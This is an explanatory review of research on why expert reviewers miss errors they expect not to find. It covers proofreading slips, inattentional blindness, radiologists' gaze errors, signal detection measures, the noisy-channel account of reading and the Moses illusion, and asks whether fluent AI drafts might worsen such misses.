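# How expectations make experts miss errors, and whether AI output makes it worse

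## Terms and the stages at which an error is missed

An expectation-driven miss is a reviewer's failure to report an error because of what they expected to find, even though they had the knowledge and the opportunity to recognise it. For example, a researcher proofreads a new paper, sends it off, and gets it back with several obvious typos marked. The researcher can spell, was looking for typos, and had the misspelt words in full view. *Normal blindness* (Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe, 2022) groups this example with drivers who look towards a motorcyclist and fail to see him, and radiologists who overlook a visible tumour. Psychologists have mostly studied such failures separately, under different names. These failures are now also relevant to checking drafts written by AI systems, because fluent and plausible text may encourage the expectations that make reviewers miss errors.

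A miss does not qualify if it comes from a lack of knowledge. A lawyer who does not know that a later court overruled a case cannot catch a brief that relies on it, whatever the lawyer expects. Such ignorance may account for fewer professional errors than one would think. *Automaticity as a Hidden Cost of Expertise* (Burgoyne, 2019) cites an estimate by Graber, Franklin and Gordon that 74% of diagnostic failures in medicine come from something other than missing knowledge. Burgoyne attributes only some of these to automatic pattern recognition.

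Carelessness is also a poor general explanation. In laboratory searches for a letter T among Ls, the display stays up until the observer answers, yet observers still report no T on 5–10% of the displays that contain one. Lack of time is harder to separate from expectation, because people in a hurry rely more on what they expect. Burgoyne describes an experiment in which hospital residents made significantly more misdiagnoses on written cases when they had to answer at once than when they answered after up to eight minutes of guided analysis. The definition covers only reviewers who could have kept looking.

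The hardest part to establish is that the reviewer's expectation caused the miss. The cause can't be determined from the miss alone, so an experimenter has to change what the reviewer expects, keep the error the same, and see whether detection changes.

### Where an error can be lost

A reviewer can miss an error at any of four stages. The reviewer may never look at it. They may look at it but not perceive it, as when someone reads "the the" as a single "the". They may perceive something odd but explain it away, for instance by deciding that two totals differ only through rounding. Or they may notice the error but not report it, because they are unsure or think it too small to raise. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2023) make finer distinctions in *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)* and add forgetting. In a driving simulator, drivers who had looked straight at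 a motorcycle were more likely to leave it out of their report the more head movements they made between looking and reporting.

An older classification in radiology is based on eye tracking. Kundel and colleagues recorded where clinicians looked as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules, small round spots that can be early cancers, and sorted the misses by gaze. A miss was a search error if the eyes never landed on the nodule, a recognition error if they landed there briefly and moved on, and a decision error if they stayed longer but the clinician still reported nothing. *What do experts look at and what do experts find* (Wolfe, Wu and colleagues, 2021) puts the boundary between brief and long at 480 milliseconds, while *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* gives 600 milliseconds within 2.8 degrees of the nodule. Both report that about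 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors.

Search errors correspond to the first stage, and recognition errors roughly to the second. Decision errors cover the other two stages, because gaze time doesn't show whether a radiologist judged a shadow harmless or had doubts and kept quiet.

The time limit is a questionable convention. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* points out that different abnormalities take different times to recognise, so a single cut-off may well put some misses in the wrong class. Wolfe, Wu and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which 300 milliseconds was enough to detect 85% of nodules that observers viewed directly, so some misses below the cut-off may be decision errors.

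Another problem is that an eye tracker records where the eyes point, not what the reader takes in. In their own study, Wolfe and colleagues tracked the eyes of 17 readers as they examined 80 mammograms, 60 of which showed a mass. Even when a reader's gaze rested within two degrees of the mass, it had only about a one-in-three chance of reaching the mass in the next three eye movements. The proportions of error types also vary with the material. Decision errors are the most common type in lung screening with X-rays but were relatively few in a study of lung CT, and search errors almost vanished in a "fly-through" examination of the colon, according to *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*. This variation is a reason not to apply the 30/25/45 split to people who check documents.

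Asking reviewers where they looked does not help much. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes a test in which observers viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked on twelve places where they thought their eyes had rested. They did no better than when they guessed where somebody else would have looked. A reviewer can therefore sincerely but mistakenly believe that they checked a paragraph.

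Three named effects recur in this literature, and they act at different points:

- The proofreader's error is reading the word or letter that context predicts instead of the one on the page, and it acts at the second stage or the third.
- Inattentional blindness is failing to notice a fully visible but unexpected thing while attending to another task, and it acts mainly at the second stage: most radiologists who missed a gorilla in a lung scan had looked at or near it.
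- The Einstellung effect is the blocking of a better solution by a familiar one that comes to mind first, and it acts at the first stage, by keeping the eyes on whatever fits the familiar idea.

Eye tracking provides unusually direct evidence for that last placement. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) reports that expert chess players who had found a well-known way to win kept looking mostly at the squares that mattered to that win, even while they said they were looking for a shorter one.

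It is uncertain at which stage a proofreader misses an error. In *Failure to detect function word repetitions and omissions in reading*, Staub, Dodge and Cohen (2018) had 51 students read sentences and say whether anything was wrong with them. The students caught a repeated "the" 46% of the time, and only 66% of the time when their eyes had landed on both copies, so skipping cannot be the main cause. Staub and colleagues propose that readers unconsciously attribute the repetition to a slip of their own eye movements, which would be a kind of explaining away. But in *Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions?*, Huang and Staub (2021) acknowledge that when readers miss an error, their eye movements generally show no sign that it registered. They suggest a mechanism that could reconcile this finding with the earlier proposal.

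Wolfe and colleagues, in *Normal blindness*, fit most of these failures into a single model. Each time the eyes pause, the viewer selects a few of the many items in range. Evidence about each selected item builds up until it reaches the threshold for one identification or another. One timer drops any item that takes too long, and another ends the whole search. Expectation can affect every step. It guides the selection, raises the threshold for unlikely things, and influences how soon the viewer gives up.

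Wolfe and colleagues' best evidence that people can attend to a target and still miss it comes from a task in which observers searched for both particular objects (this shoe, this bell) and whole categories (any fruit, any animal). When the particular objects were much more common, observers missed the category members at seven times the rate, though the researchers see no reason why observers would have selected them for attention less often. Identifying a lemon as a fruit takes slightly longer than recognizing a known shoe, and on their account the viewer has moved on by then.

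### Sensitivity and criterion

A reviewer may miss errors because they have trouble detecting them or because they are reluctant to report them, and the miss rate alone cannot show which. Signal detection theory, the standard framework for such judgements, separates the two. Sensitivity (d') measures how well a reviewer can tell faulty items from sound ones, regardless of how readily they report errors. The criterion (c) measures how much evidence the reviewer requires before reporting an error. Both are calculated from the hit rate (H), the share of faulty items that the reviewer reports, and the false-alarm rate (FA), the share of sound items that the reviewer reports as faulty.

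d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A positive c means the checker is biased towards reporting no error.

Suppose that two reviewers each check 200 passages, of which 100 contain a fault.

| Outcome | Passage | Response | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
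|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | faulty | reports an error | 84 | 50 |
| Miss | faulty | reports nothing | 16 | 50 |
| False alarm | sound | reports an error | 16 | 2 |
| Correct rejection | sound | reports nothing | 84 | 98 |

For reviewer A, d' is 1 − (−1) = 2 and c is 0. For reviewer B, d' is 0 − (−2), again about 2, but c is about 1. The two can tell good passages from bad equally well, but B misses three times as many faults. B also raises far fewer needless queries, which an editor with a deadline might prefer. The theory has a formula for the best setting, which depends on how common faults are and how bad each kind of mistake is.

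Real observers can have the same bias as B. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, a set of five experiments with 25,000 people, participants did a small visual task and then answered whether they had noticed anything unusual. In one experiment, 71% of those shown an unexpected item said yes, as did 7% of those shown none, which gives a d' of about 2 and a c of 0.45. In another, participants who said they had noticed nothing had to guess which side an extra line had appeared on, and 63.6% got it right, compared with 50% expected by chance. If those with no information guessed at random, about 27% of these supposedly blind observers had picked up something. So part of what researchers count as blindness belongs to the fourth stage.

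Failures at the first two stages lower sensitivity, while reluctance to report appears as a stricter criterion. Explaining away can look like either. Sensitivity and criterion also affect each other, as Nartker and colleagues note, since a person who saw something poorly has good reason to be cautious about reporting it. The distinction matters for remedies because instructions or incentives can loosen a criterion, which also produces more false alarms, but will not by themselves make a fault easier to tell from sound text.

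### Why expectations usually help

An expert without expectations would be far too slow. Wu and Wolfe give the example of people looking for a pepper grinder in their own kitchen. They don't search the floor, so they fail to find the grinder on the rare day it is there. As radiologists gain expertise, they look at less of the image. In one study, radiologists searched an average of 26% of the lung tissue in a scan, but that portion contained 75% of the nodules. In another, experts who saw a chest X-ray for a fifth of a second classified it correctly about 70% of the time.

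The same habit can make experts miss something unusual when it does appear. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, hid an image of a gorilla in a fingerprint and found that professional analysts missed the large version more often than novices did. They concluded that the analysts were skilled at filtering out irrelevant information, which seems fair, since the gorilla had no bearing on the match. Across 14 studies, Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues (2022), in *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?*, found that 56% of experts and 62% of novices missed the unexpected thing. That difference is too uncertain to rely on, so expertise gives at most slight protection against such misses.

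### What a comparison of AI and human drafts must separate

The question about AI is whether expectations make reviewers miss more errors in its polished, plausible output than in rough human drafts. Comparing how many errors reviewers miss in each would not answer this, because the two kinds of text differ in at least four ways.

Surface polish means correct grammar, clean formatting and fluent wording, whether or not the content is right. Clumsy prose may put a reader on guard, or it may use up attention the reader needs for the facts, so it is not obvious in advance whether polish makes errors easier or harder to catch. The source label is what a reviewer is told about who or what produced the work. An experimenter can change the label without changing the text, and it could make the reviewer either more trusting or more suspicious.

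Some kinds of error are harder to catch than others, whoever makes them. Staub and colleagues found that the same students, given the same sentences and instructions, caught a repeated "the" 46% of the time and a repeated noun 90% of the time. If AI drafts contain more of the hard-to-catch errors, reviewers will miss more errors in them even if polish and labels have no effect. Experimenters can avoid this problem by inserting the same known errors, called planted errors, into both AI and human drafts.

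When errors are rare, reviewers become less willing to report a possible fault and quicker to stop looking, so they may miss a larger share of the faults in a cleaner draft. They can still let fewer faults through, because there are fewer to miss. A reviewer who misses 20% of the faults in a draft with 20 of them lets four through, while one who misses 40% in a draft with five lets two through.

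## Why proofreaders read the word they expect

Proofreaders miss errors because of how people ordinarily read. Half a century of eye tracking has shown that skilled readers look directly at most words, and usually slow down or go back as soon as a word does not fit, so it is puzzling that they miss errors at all. In 1967 the reading researcher Kenneth Goodman proposed that skilled readers sample a few letters and guess the rest, which would explain why an author can reread a paper many times and miss the same misprint every time. Huang and Staub reject most of this theory.

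### From the page to the sentence

A reader's eyes rest on one spot for about 225 milliseconds and then jump about eight letters ahead. Readers never look directly at up to a third of the words, according to figures Burgoyne collects. In one study Burgoyne cites, readers looked at 83% of content words (nouns, verbs and adjectives) but only 38% of function words (mainly grammatical words, such as "the" and "of"). Most of that gap is probably because function words are short and common. When other researchers matched the two kinds for length and frequency, readers skipped about 17% of each.

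While looking at one word, readers also see the next one less sharply. If that word is predictable, they can easily recognise it and may skip it. But Huang and Staub point out that readers rarely skip a word because of context alone. If another word or string of letters appears where the predictable word should be, they usually look directly at it.

Huang and Staub use E-Z Reader 10, a model of eye movements that divides the reading of a word into steps. The reader picks up the word's rough shape and then senses that it is familiar. The eyes then start to prepare their next jump, before the reader has fully identified the word. After identifying it, the reader fits the word into the grammar and meaning of the sentence while already working on the next one. If the word doesn't fit, the eyes tend to go back.

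Predicting words speeds up this process but also makes misspellings easier to miss. In *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior* (Harris and Perfetti, 2016), students proofread a 14-page biography of Al Gore with 40 planted misspellings, each with one wrong vowel. Some students read about the "solar sistem", where "system" is easy to predict, while others saw the same misspelling in "cosmos sistem", where it is not. The 71 students in the analysis caught about 86% of the misspellings in hard-to-predict words. In predictable words, they caught 84% when the wrong vowel was in a stressed syllable and 77% when it was in an unstressed one.

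This design comes close to isolating expectation as the cause. The effect is modest. The extra difficulty with unstressed syllables was significant across students but not across words, so it may depend on the particular words used. Harris and Perfetti did not track eye movements, so the students may simply have spent less time on the predictable words. Earlier eye-tracking studies found that readers look at such words less often and more briefly.

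In a second experiment, Harris and Perfetti told 52 other students to put finding errors ahead of understanding the text, but this did not remove the effect. The students caught 84% of the misspellings, against 83% in the first experiment, and were still better at spotting them in the unpredictable words. However, more than half doubted that finding mistakes was the experiment's real purpose, so they may not have followed the instruction fully.

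### Which errors survive

Huang and Staub compare the results of very similar experiments in which students read single sentences and then said whether anything was wrong:

| Error | Example | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated "the" | Amanda jumped off the the swing | 46% |
| Missing "the" | Amanda jumped off swing | 67% |
| Neighbouring words swapped | The boy on sat the school bus | about 86% |
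| Repeated noun | Amanda jumped off the swing swing | about 90% |

People miss doubled and missing words even when they are looking for them. Harris and Perfetti told their students to look for exactly these errors and gave them a practice paragraph, but the students caught only 48% of the repetitions and 52% of the omissions. Reading aloud, a common remedy, does not catch every repeated word either. In a study by Healy and Zangara (2017), described by Huang and Staub, people read aloud sentences containing "the the" or "one one". They left out a "the" more than 30% of the time, but a "one" less than 5% of the time.

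Beginning readers rarely skip words, yet they miss a repeated "the" more often than adults do. Huang and Staub report a small study of 17 children aged seven and eight, who read slowly and often looked directly at both copies of the word. The children reported an error in 18% of the sentences with a repeated "the" and in 17% of the sentences with no error, so their sensitivity (d') was about zero. However, they caught 70% of the repeated nouns.

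Real words used by mistake are somewhat harder to catch than misspellings. Burgoyne planted 20 errors in each of a set of student essays. Half were misspellings, such as "nofes" for "notes", and half were real words in the wrong place, such as "like" for "life". Over three rounds of proofreading, students caught 87–91% of the misspellings and 81–85% of the wrong words, though the difference was significant in only two of the rounds. A simple spelling checker is also more likely to miss a wrong word than a misspelling.

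In all three rounds, Burgoyne's students caught significantly fewer errors in function words (82–84%) than in content words (89–91%). The function words were nearly a letter shorter on average, so length may explain some of the difference. But length does not explain why people read "one one" aloud correctly and stumble over "the the", since both words have three letters.

Inattention probably explains some misses. In a 2012 study by Schad and colleagues, which Huang and Staub describe, readers' eye movements responded less to features such as word frequency just before an error they went on to miss. That study used only glaring errors, such as two words swapped from opposite ends of a sentence. Huang and Staub used subtler errors and found that slower readers caught slightly more of them, but individual readers did not speed up on the sentences whose errors they missed, so they seem to have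 read those sentences normally.

### The noisy-channel account

Huang and Staub favour an explanation that takes its name from communication engineering, where a noisy channel is a line that sometimes garbles a message. Writers make slips and readers' eyes make mistakes, so the words a reader perceives may not be the ones the writer meant. Gibson and colleagues (2013) proposed that readers work back to the intended sentence by combining two things: how likely the writer was to mean it, and how likely it was to turn into what the reader perceived. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, combines them as follows:

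P(intended | perceived) = P(perceived | intended) × P(intended) / P(perceived)

P(intended) is the prior, the probability of a candidate sentence before the reader takes in the words. P(perceived | intended) is the probability that the reader would see these words if the writer had intended that sentence. P(perceived) is the same for every candidate, so it cancels when the reader compares two of them. Nobody thinks readers do this consciously.

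Here is an example with invented numbers. Someone reads "a letter form the bank". After "a letter", suppose that "from" has a prior of 0.999 and "form" a prior of 0.001. Suppose also that a writer who means "from" types "form" 1% of the time, and that a writer who means "form" always types it correctly. The two explanations of the word on the page then compare like this:

- The writer meant "from" and slipped: 0.999 × 0.01 = 0.00999
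- The writer meant "form": 0.001 × 1 = 0.001

The odds favour "from" by about 10 to 1, even though the word on the page is "form". A reader who wants to know what the letter is about reads the word as "from" and moves on.

The result depends on how often the writer slips. If the rate were 0.1% instead of 1%, the odds would be about even. At 0.01%, they would favour "form" by 10 to 1, and the reader should take the strange word at face value. On this account, the more confident a reader is in the writer's typing, the less likely they are to correct the text silently.

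This explanation is incomplete. A proofreader who concludes that the writer probably meant "from" has also concluded that "form" is a typo, so the inference should reveal the error unless something else happens too. The reader may keep the meaning but lose track of the exact word, or may assume the mistake was in their own reading and so report nothing. The second possibility fits a repeated "the" particularly well, because readers often identify "the" before their eyes reach it and then land on it anyway, so they are used to taking in the same "the" twice. This is less likely to happen with a long noun.

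Much of the evidence for the theory comes from questions about implausible sentences. Gibson and colleagues showed people "The mother gave the candle the daughter" and asked whether the daughter received something. Many readers answered as though the sentence were missing a "to". They were much less willing to ignore the "to" in "The mother gave the daughter to the candle", as the theory predicts if people accidentally drop small words more often than they add them. The prior also mattered, since readers corrected the test sentences less often when the experiment contained many other implausible ones.

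Huang and Staub note that this method has a weakness, because someone who answers that the daughter received something may have noticed the missing word and then given the sensible answer. Studies of reading as it happens provide more persuasive evidence. In one, by Keshev and Meltzer-Asscher (2021), readers of Hebrew seemed to see grammatical errors in correct sentences whose true structure was very unusual. Expectation can evidently produce false alarms as well as misses.

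The theory does not easily explain two of the findings. If readers restore missing words more readily than they ignore extra ones, they should overlook a missing "the" more often than a repeated one, but the students overlooked the repeated one more often. The idea that readers blame their own eyes can explain this, but only as an extra assumption about one kind of error.

Readers' eyes also do not measurably slow down at an error they miss. They ought to hesitate if, as Gibson and colleagues describe, they perceive the faulty sentence and then correct it. But when students missed a repeated "the", they looked at each copy for as long as they looked at the single "the" in a correct sentence, and they went back to it just as often. Huang and Staub found no detectable disruption when readers missed a swap either, although the eyes slowed clearly when readers noticed one.

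Later experiments point the same way. *Perceptual inference corrects function word errors in reading* (Staub, McMurray and Wickett, 2024) found that function-word errors disrupt eye movements only when readers notice them. *Agreement Errors Disrupt Eye Movements in Reading Only When They Are Detected* (Staub, Wolf and Dillon) found the same for mismatches between a singular subject and a plural verb. *The Function/Content Word Distinction and Eye Movements in Reading* (Staub, 2024) reports two very large eye-tracking experiments that also count against the simple idea that people overlook errors in function words because they spend less time on them.

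To reconcile these results with the theory, Huang and Staub suggest that readers sometimes identify two words before fitting either into the sentence. In "The boy on sat the school bus", a reader who has identified "on" but not yet placed it when "sat" arrives can fit the two together as "sat on". The reader then corrects the order as a normal part of building the sentence, early enough that their eyes never stop. Huang and Staub had not tested this proposal directly. They suggest recording brain activity alongside eye movements, which might show whether a reader registers an error that doesn't affect their eye movements.

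The main rival explanation, from Mirault and colleagues (2018), is that readers process several words at once and sometimes recognise them in the wrong order. That could explain why readers miss swapped words, but it is harder to see how it would make them overlook a missing word, or miss "the the" five times as often as "swing swing". In other experiments, people who saw two words very briefly seemed able to process only one of them. The noisy-channel account covers more kinds of error, which is a good reason to prefer it, but it does not yet predict how often readers will miss each kind.

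### Whether familiar text is harder to check

The first experiments found that people proofread text better when they already know it. In Levy's *Proofreading familiar text* (1983), some participants read correct versions of short passages several times and then proofread versions with misspellings such as "ahout" for "about". Others proofread the passages without having seen them before. Burgoyne puts the familiar group's advantage at about 10% more errors caught, and they were also faster. If expectation hides errors, familiar text should instead be harder to check, and people's own text hardest of all.

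In a second paper, *Proofreading familiar text*, Levy and Begin (1984) removed a possible flaw in the earlier design and again found that people caught errors faster and more accurately in familiar passages. Their further experiments suggested that readers of familiar text still analyse both the letters and the meaning, but do so more efficiently. In a 1986 study, Levy and other colleagues found the same advantage for real words in the wrong place, such as "sail" for "sale", which readers would miss if they were only scanning for odd-looking strings of letters.

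Writing a text might create a different kind of familiarity from reading it. Daneman and Stainton (1993) had students spend 30 minutes writing an essay about student life and then, 20 minutes later, proofread an essay with planted errors. Some checked their own essay, some checked another student's essay after reading it three times, and some checked another student's essay that was new to them. According to Burgoyne, students who had already read the other student's essay caught 7 percentage points more errors than those who had not, which agrees with Levy. But students who checked their own essay caught 20 points fewer than those who had already read the other student's. Psychologists call this disadvantage the self-generation effect in proofreading.

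In a second experiment the students waited two weeks, and the disadvantage disappeared. Daneman and Stainton concluded that extreme familiarity had caused it. On their account, writers with the text fresh in memory use an occasional word as a cue and fill in the rest from what they remember. The groups were small, with 10 people each in the first experiment and 20 each in the second.

Pilotti and colleagues studied which kinds of familiarity help proofreaders. In two of their studies, from 2005 and 2006, summarised by Harris and Perfetti, people became better at noticing misspellings in a passage after typing it out, but not after writing their own essay from its contents. In 2012, Pilotti and Chodorow found that people caught fewer errors as familiarity increased, even though they had written no essays. They suspected that their materials were responsible, because their participants proofread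 sentences taken out of essays they had studied, whereas Levy's proofread whole essays. If so, knowing a text may help only when the reader can follow it from beginning to end.

Burgoyne then repeated the essay experiment with eye tracking and larger groups. Students wrote about 500 words on student life. While they took a reading test, an experimenter corrected their mistakes and a program added 20 new ones. Each student then proofread either their own essay or another student's. The 33 who checked their own caught 88.6% of the errors, and the 30 who checked another student's caught 83.3%. The difference was not quite significant and was in the opposite direction to the self-generation effect. For wrong words alone, students checking their own essays did significantly better, catching 89% against 80%.

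When students proofread their own essays, their eye movements were much as Daneman and Stainton would have expected. Their eyes made fewer stops (661 on average, against 777 for students checking someone else's essay) and longer jumps. They inspected the page less thoroughly but did no worse, presumably because they knew what the sentences were meant to say. Waiting a week did not help. Students who returned to their own essays after a week caught 84% of the errors, while those checking someone else's caught 88%, a difference well within chance.

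It was possible that the students had written too quickly to remember much. In a second experiment, with 100 new students, Burgoyne had half of them spend five minutes memorising the essay they were about to check:

| Essay | Not studied | Studied |
|---|---|---|
| Own | 85.4% caught | 82.8% caught |
| Another student's | 85.6% caught | 88.8% caught |

As predicted, studying the essays seems to hurt authors a little and help everyone else. But none of these overall differences was statistically significant. The closest was the 6-point gap between the two groups that studied (p = .051). It is also unclear whether studying made the essays any more familiar to their authors. On a ten-item memory test, authors who had studied their essays scored 9.8 and those who had not studied scored 9.6, so the test was too easy to show a difference.

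Burgoyne pooled all four comparisons and estimated the disadvantage of checking one's own work at about a tenth of a standard deviation. The 95% confidence interval ran from a disadvantage of 0.58 to an advantage of 0.35. The first experiment had a 98% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Daneman and Stainton reported. Its failure to find one is strong evidence against a disadvantage of that size under similar conditions, but a small disadvantage could easily exist.

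Taken literally, "you cannot proofread your own work" is false, since Burgoyne's students caught between 83% and 89% of the errors in their own essays. Authors may be at a modest disadvantage when they know the text almost by heart, but the only clear evidence comes from one small experiment that did not replicate. However, the experiments used planted errors, and Burgoyne removed the students' own mistakes first. An author checking a real draft has to find slips they made themselves and may have already missed once while writing. Another reader could still be useful for catching errors that the author does not know are errors, though expectation is not why the author misses those.

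Nearly all of this evidence comes from university students, so it is hard to say how far it applies to professional editors. Reading practice clearly matters, since adults catch a repeated "the" far more often than children do. In Harris and Perfetti's first experiment, students with larger vocabularies also caught more misspellings. But among the 55 students who took the skill tests, predictable words reduced error detection about as much for the better readers and spellers as for the weaker ones. Professional editors may catch more errors overall and still miss more of them in predictable words than in unpredictable ones.

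## Why readers accept a false statement that fits its sentence

A reader can read every word of a sentence correctly and still miss that it is false. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", even though they know the ark in the Bible was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. Spotting the error in that question is more like fact-checking a draft than proofreading is, because the wrong word is spelt correctly, the grammar is sound, and readers can find the error only by using what they know.

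### How often people miss the wrong name

Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated the illusion in 1981. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) describes their experiments. In the first, they warned participants that some questions might be distorted and impossible to answer. Four questions contained a wrong term, and people who knew the relevant facts still answered 52.3% of these as if nothing were wrong. In a second experiment, participants judged statements true or false instead, and the rate fell to 26.5%. A third experiment varied the name of the person who took the animals on the ark. People accepted a wrong name more often the closer its meaning was to the correct one, and the illusion disappeared when the name was Nixon.

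Four questions are too few to give a reliable percentage, but later researchers used dozens. *Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002) tabulates two decades of such experiments in English, Dutch and French. When the wrong term was closely related to the right one, people typically missed between a quarter and a half of the errors.

### Partial matching

The leading explanation is that readers check whether a term fits the topic well enough, not whether it is identical to the one in memory. Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996), in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, describe a process that runs roughly like this:

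1. The words of the question activate related concepts in memory. "Animals" and "ark" lead to the stored story of the flood.
2. "Moses" activates what the reader knows about him: he is a biblical figure, an old man with a beard, and part of a story about water.
3. Those features have links to the flood story too, so "Moses" adds to its activation. More links, and stronger ones, make the name seem to fit better.
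4. If the match passes a threshold, the reader accepts the question and retrieves the answer, "two".

Nixon has no obvious links to the flood. Total activation is also limited on this account, so his name takes some of it away from the story and the match fails. *The Moses illusion* describes a two-pass version, in which readers inspect a word carefully on the second pass if it matched poorly on the first. Moses usually matches well enough to avoid that inspection.

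Büttner wrote sets of sentences that show the contrast. Each has a correct term, a related term that might slip through, and an obviously wrong one:

| Sentence | Correct | Related | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hero whose weakness is kryptonite | Superman | Batman | Thatcher |
| She pricked her finger and slept for a century | Sleeping Beauty | Snow White | Cilla Black |
| Where Neil Armstrong walked | moon | sun | carpet |
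| The main ingredient of guacamole | avocados | artichokes | strawberries |

Smaller differences in relatedness also matter. In a Dutch experiment by van Oostendorp and de Mul, which Büttner summarises, people accepted 29% of statements with a closely related wrong name and 16% of those with a less related one. Van Oostendorp and Kok then had people memorise pairs that linked words from a sentence's topic to the wrong name. This training raised the share of errors missed from 17% to 32% for the less related names, and from 30% to 44% for the closely related ones. This is good evidence that the association itself causes the misses, because the researchers changed only which words people had learned to connect.

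Whether people notice a wrong term also depends on the topic. Barton and Sanford asked people where to bury the survivors of an air crash, and by Büttner's figures 60% noticed the problem. When the question instead mentioned the "injured", who are also alive, 17.5% noticed. In another experiment, 26–46% of people noticed the problem when the question was about survivors of a plane crash, depending on the wording, but 73–93% noticed it when the question was about survivors of a bicycle crash. People associate plane crashes with deaths, so a question about burial seems more natural.

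Partial matching is usually useful because people rarely meet a fact in the exact words they learned it in. Kamas and colleagues mention S., a man with an extraordinary memory whom the psychologist Alexander Luria studied. S. had trouble recognising faces because their expressions kept changing, and he had the same trouble with voices on the telephone.

### Rival explanations

Reder and Kusbit tested in 1991 whether people notice the mistake and politely answer the question that the experimenter must have meant. They told some participants to ignore such mistakes and others to report them. If people were noticing the mistakes anyway, ignoring them should have taken an extra step, but Kamas and colleagues report that the participants who ignored mistakes were faster and made fewer errors. Speckmann and Unkelbach objected that this test assumes people fully follow their instructions. They instead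 gave people multiple-choice questions in which one option was always that the question could not be answered. Students still answered 49% of the distorted questions as if they contained no mistake. In a second experiment, with 200 people online, the figure was 52%, even after the researchers excluded questions for which the participant could not supply the correct term afterwards.

Two studies suggest that skipping or misreading the wrong word doesn't fully explain why people miss it. Reder and Kusbit showed questions one word at a time and found that people spent, if anything, longer on the wrong word when they missed the error. When Hannon and Daneman had participants read each question aloud, the participants still caught only 53–68% of the errors, depending on the type of question, according to Büttner's table.

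Having the right fact fresh in mind doesn't help much either. When Reder and Kusbit's participants studied the relevant facts beforehand, they answered faster and knew more of the answers, but they still missed 31% of the errors, compared with 35% without studying.

Kamas and colleagues tested whether people find the answer before they have finished checking the question. They asked one group only to judge whether each question was distorted. This group took longer but missed 38% of the errors, compared with 37% for the group that also answered the questions. The judging-only group was not significantly better at telling distorted questions from undistorted ones. It was just more willing to call a question distorted, so it rejected more of both kinds.

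Lack of effort explains some of the misses, but apparently not many. Speckmann and Unkelbach offered students up to 30 cents for each correct answer and took away the same amount for each wrong one. Over two experiments with 613 students, those with the most at stake accepted 7.8 of 20 distorted questions, and those with nothing at stake accepted 8.9. The money made students choose "don't know" more often but did not increase the number of correct answers. Instructions may have more effect. In a Dutch experiment in Büttner's table, people missed 33% of the errors when the instructions balanced speed and accuracy, and 18% when they stressed accuracy. The table gives no false-alarm rates, so the second group may simply have objected more often, even when there was no error.

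That doubt applies to much of this research. When Kamas and colleagues printed the critical word in capitals, as in "MOSES", students missed 25% of the errors, compared with 34% without capitals. The students also rejected more sound questions, 9% instead of 4% in one experiment and 6% instead of 4% in the other. Their ability to tell flawed questions from sound ones improved only slightly, and part of the apparent improvement came from being more willing to call any question flawed.

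A different change improved sensitivity without significantly shifting the criterion. Before the distorted question, some students answered a question about something that distinguishes the wrong name from the right one, such as "What sea did Moses part?" They missed 30% of the errors, compared with 42% for students who had answered an unrelated question. Kamas and colleagues conclude that readers match the features of a word, not the word as a whole. Capitals draw attention to everything about Moses, including what he shares with Noah, while the question about the sea draws attention to something Noah lacks.

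One of their results fits this idea less well. Answering a question about what Moses and Noah have in common should make the wrong name seem to fit even better, but students who did so missed 41% of the errors, no more than after an unrelated question. *Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow* (2025) proposes a revised model in which correct and incorrect intuitions both influence the response. Relatedness is still central to this model, so it changes the explanation of how people decide more than the explanation of which errors are hard to catch.

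### What expertise changes

Most participants in these experiments were students answering general-knowledge questions, and an expert might be much harder to fool. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, had graduate students in biology and history answer questions about both subjects while watching for errors. One history question asked in which US state the forty-niners were searching for oil, when they were searching for gold. An article in The Conversation gives a biology example: "Water contains two atoms of helium and how many atoms of oxygen?"

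The biologists and the historians were each less likely than the other group to answer distorted questions about their own field. Because the advantage switched with the subject, general intelligence or alertness cannot explain it. Expertise also made people less likely to repeat the false information later. But the students still missed some errors in their own field, even when Cantor and Marsh printed the errors in bold and underlined them, and even though the students had probably met the correct facts many times.

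Expertise seems to help more here than it did with the hidden gorillas, probably because a false statement about biology conflicts with what a biologist knows. But the expert still has to check the statement against that knowledge, and has little reason to when a term fits the sentence well. Senior professionals might also do better than graduate students because they have more experience.

Knowing a subject involves more than having the facts in memory. According to Büttner's summary, Hannon and Daneman found that how readily people could access their knowledge was a better predictor of how they coped with closely related wrong terms than working memory, the capacity to hold several things in mind at once. Working memory was the better predictor when the rest of the sentence strongly suggested the topic.

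### Repetition and belief

Missing an error can affect what the reader later remembers. Kamas and colleagues describe an unpublished experiment in which people first read a question with the wrong term, the right term or neither, and later had to supply the term themselves. They gave the wrong term 13.8% of the time if they had seen it earlier, and about 3% otherwise. A reviewer who misses a wrong name may therefore be slightly worse at judging it on the next page.

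Repetition can also make a false statement seem truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Brashier and Marsh (2020), in *Judging Truth*, cite an analysis of more than 50 studies that found a medium-sized effect of 0.39 to 0.49 standard deviations. The usual explanation is that repeated statements are easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. This usually works because people hear the true version of a fact more often than any particular false one. Other changes that make text easier or harder to read can also affect judgements of truth.

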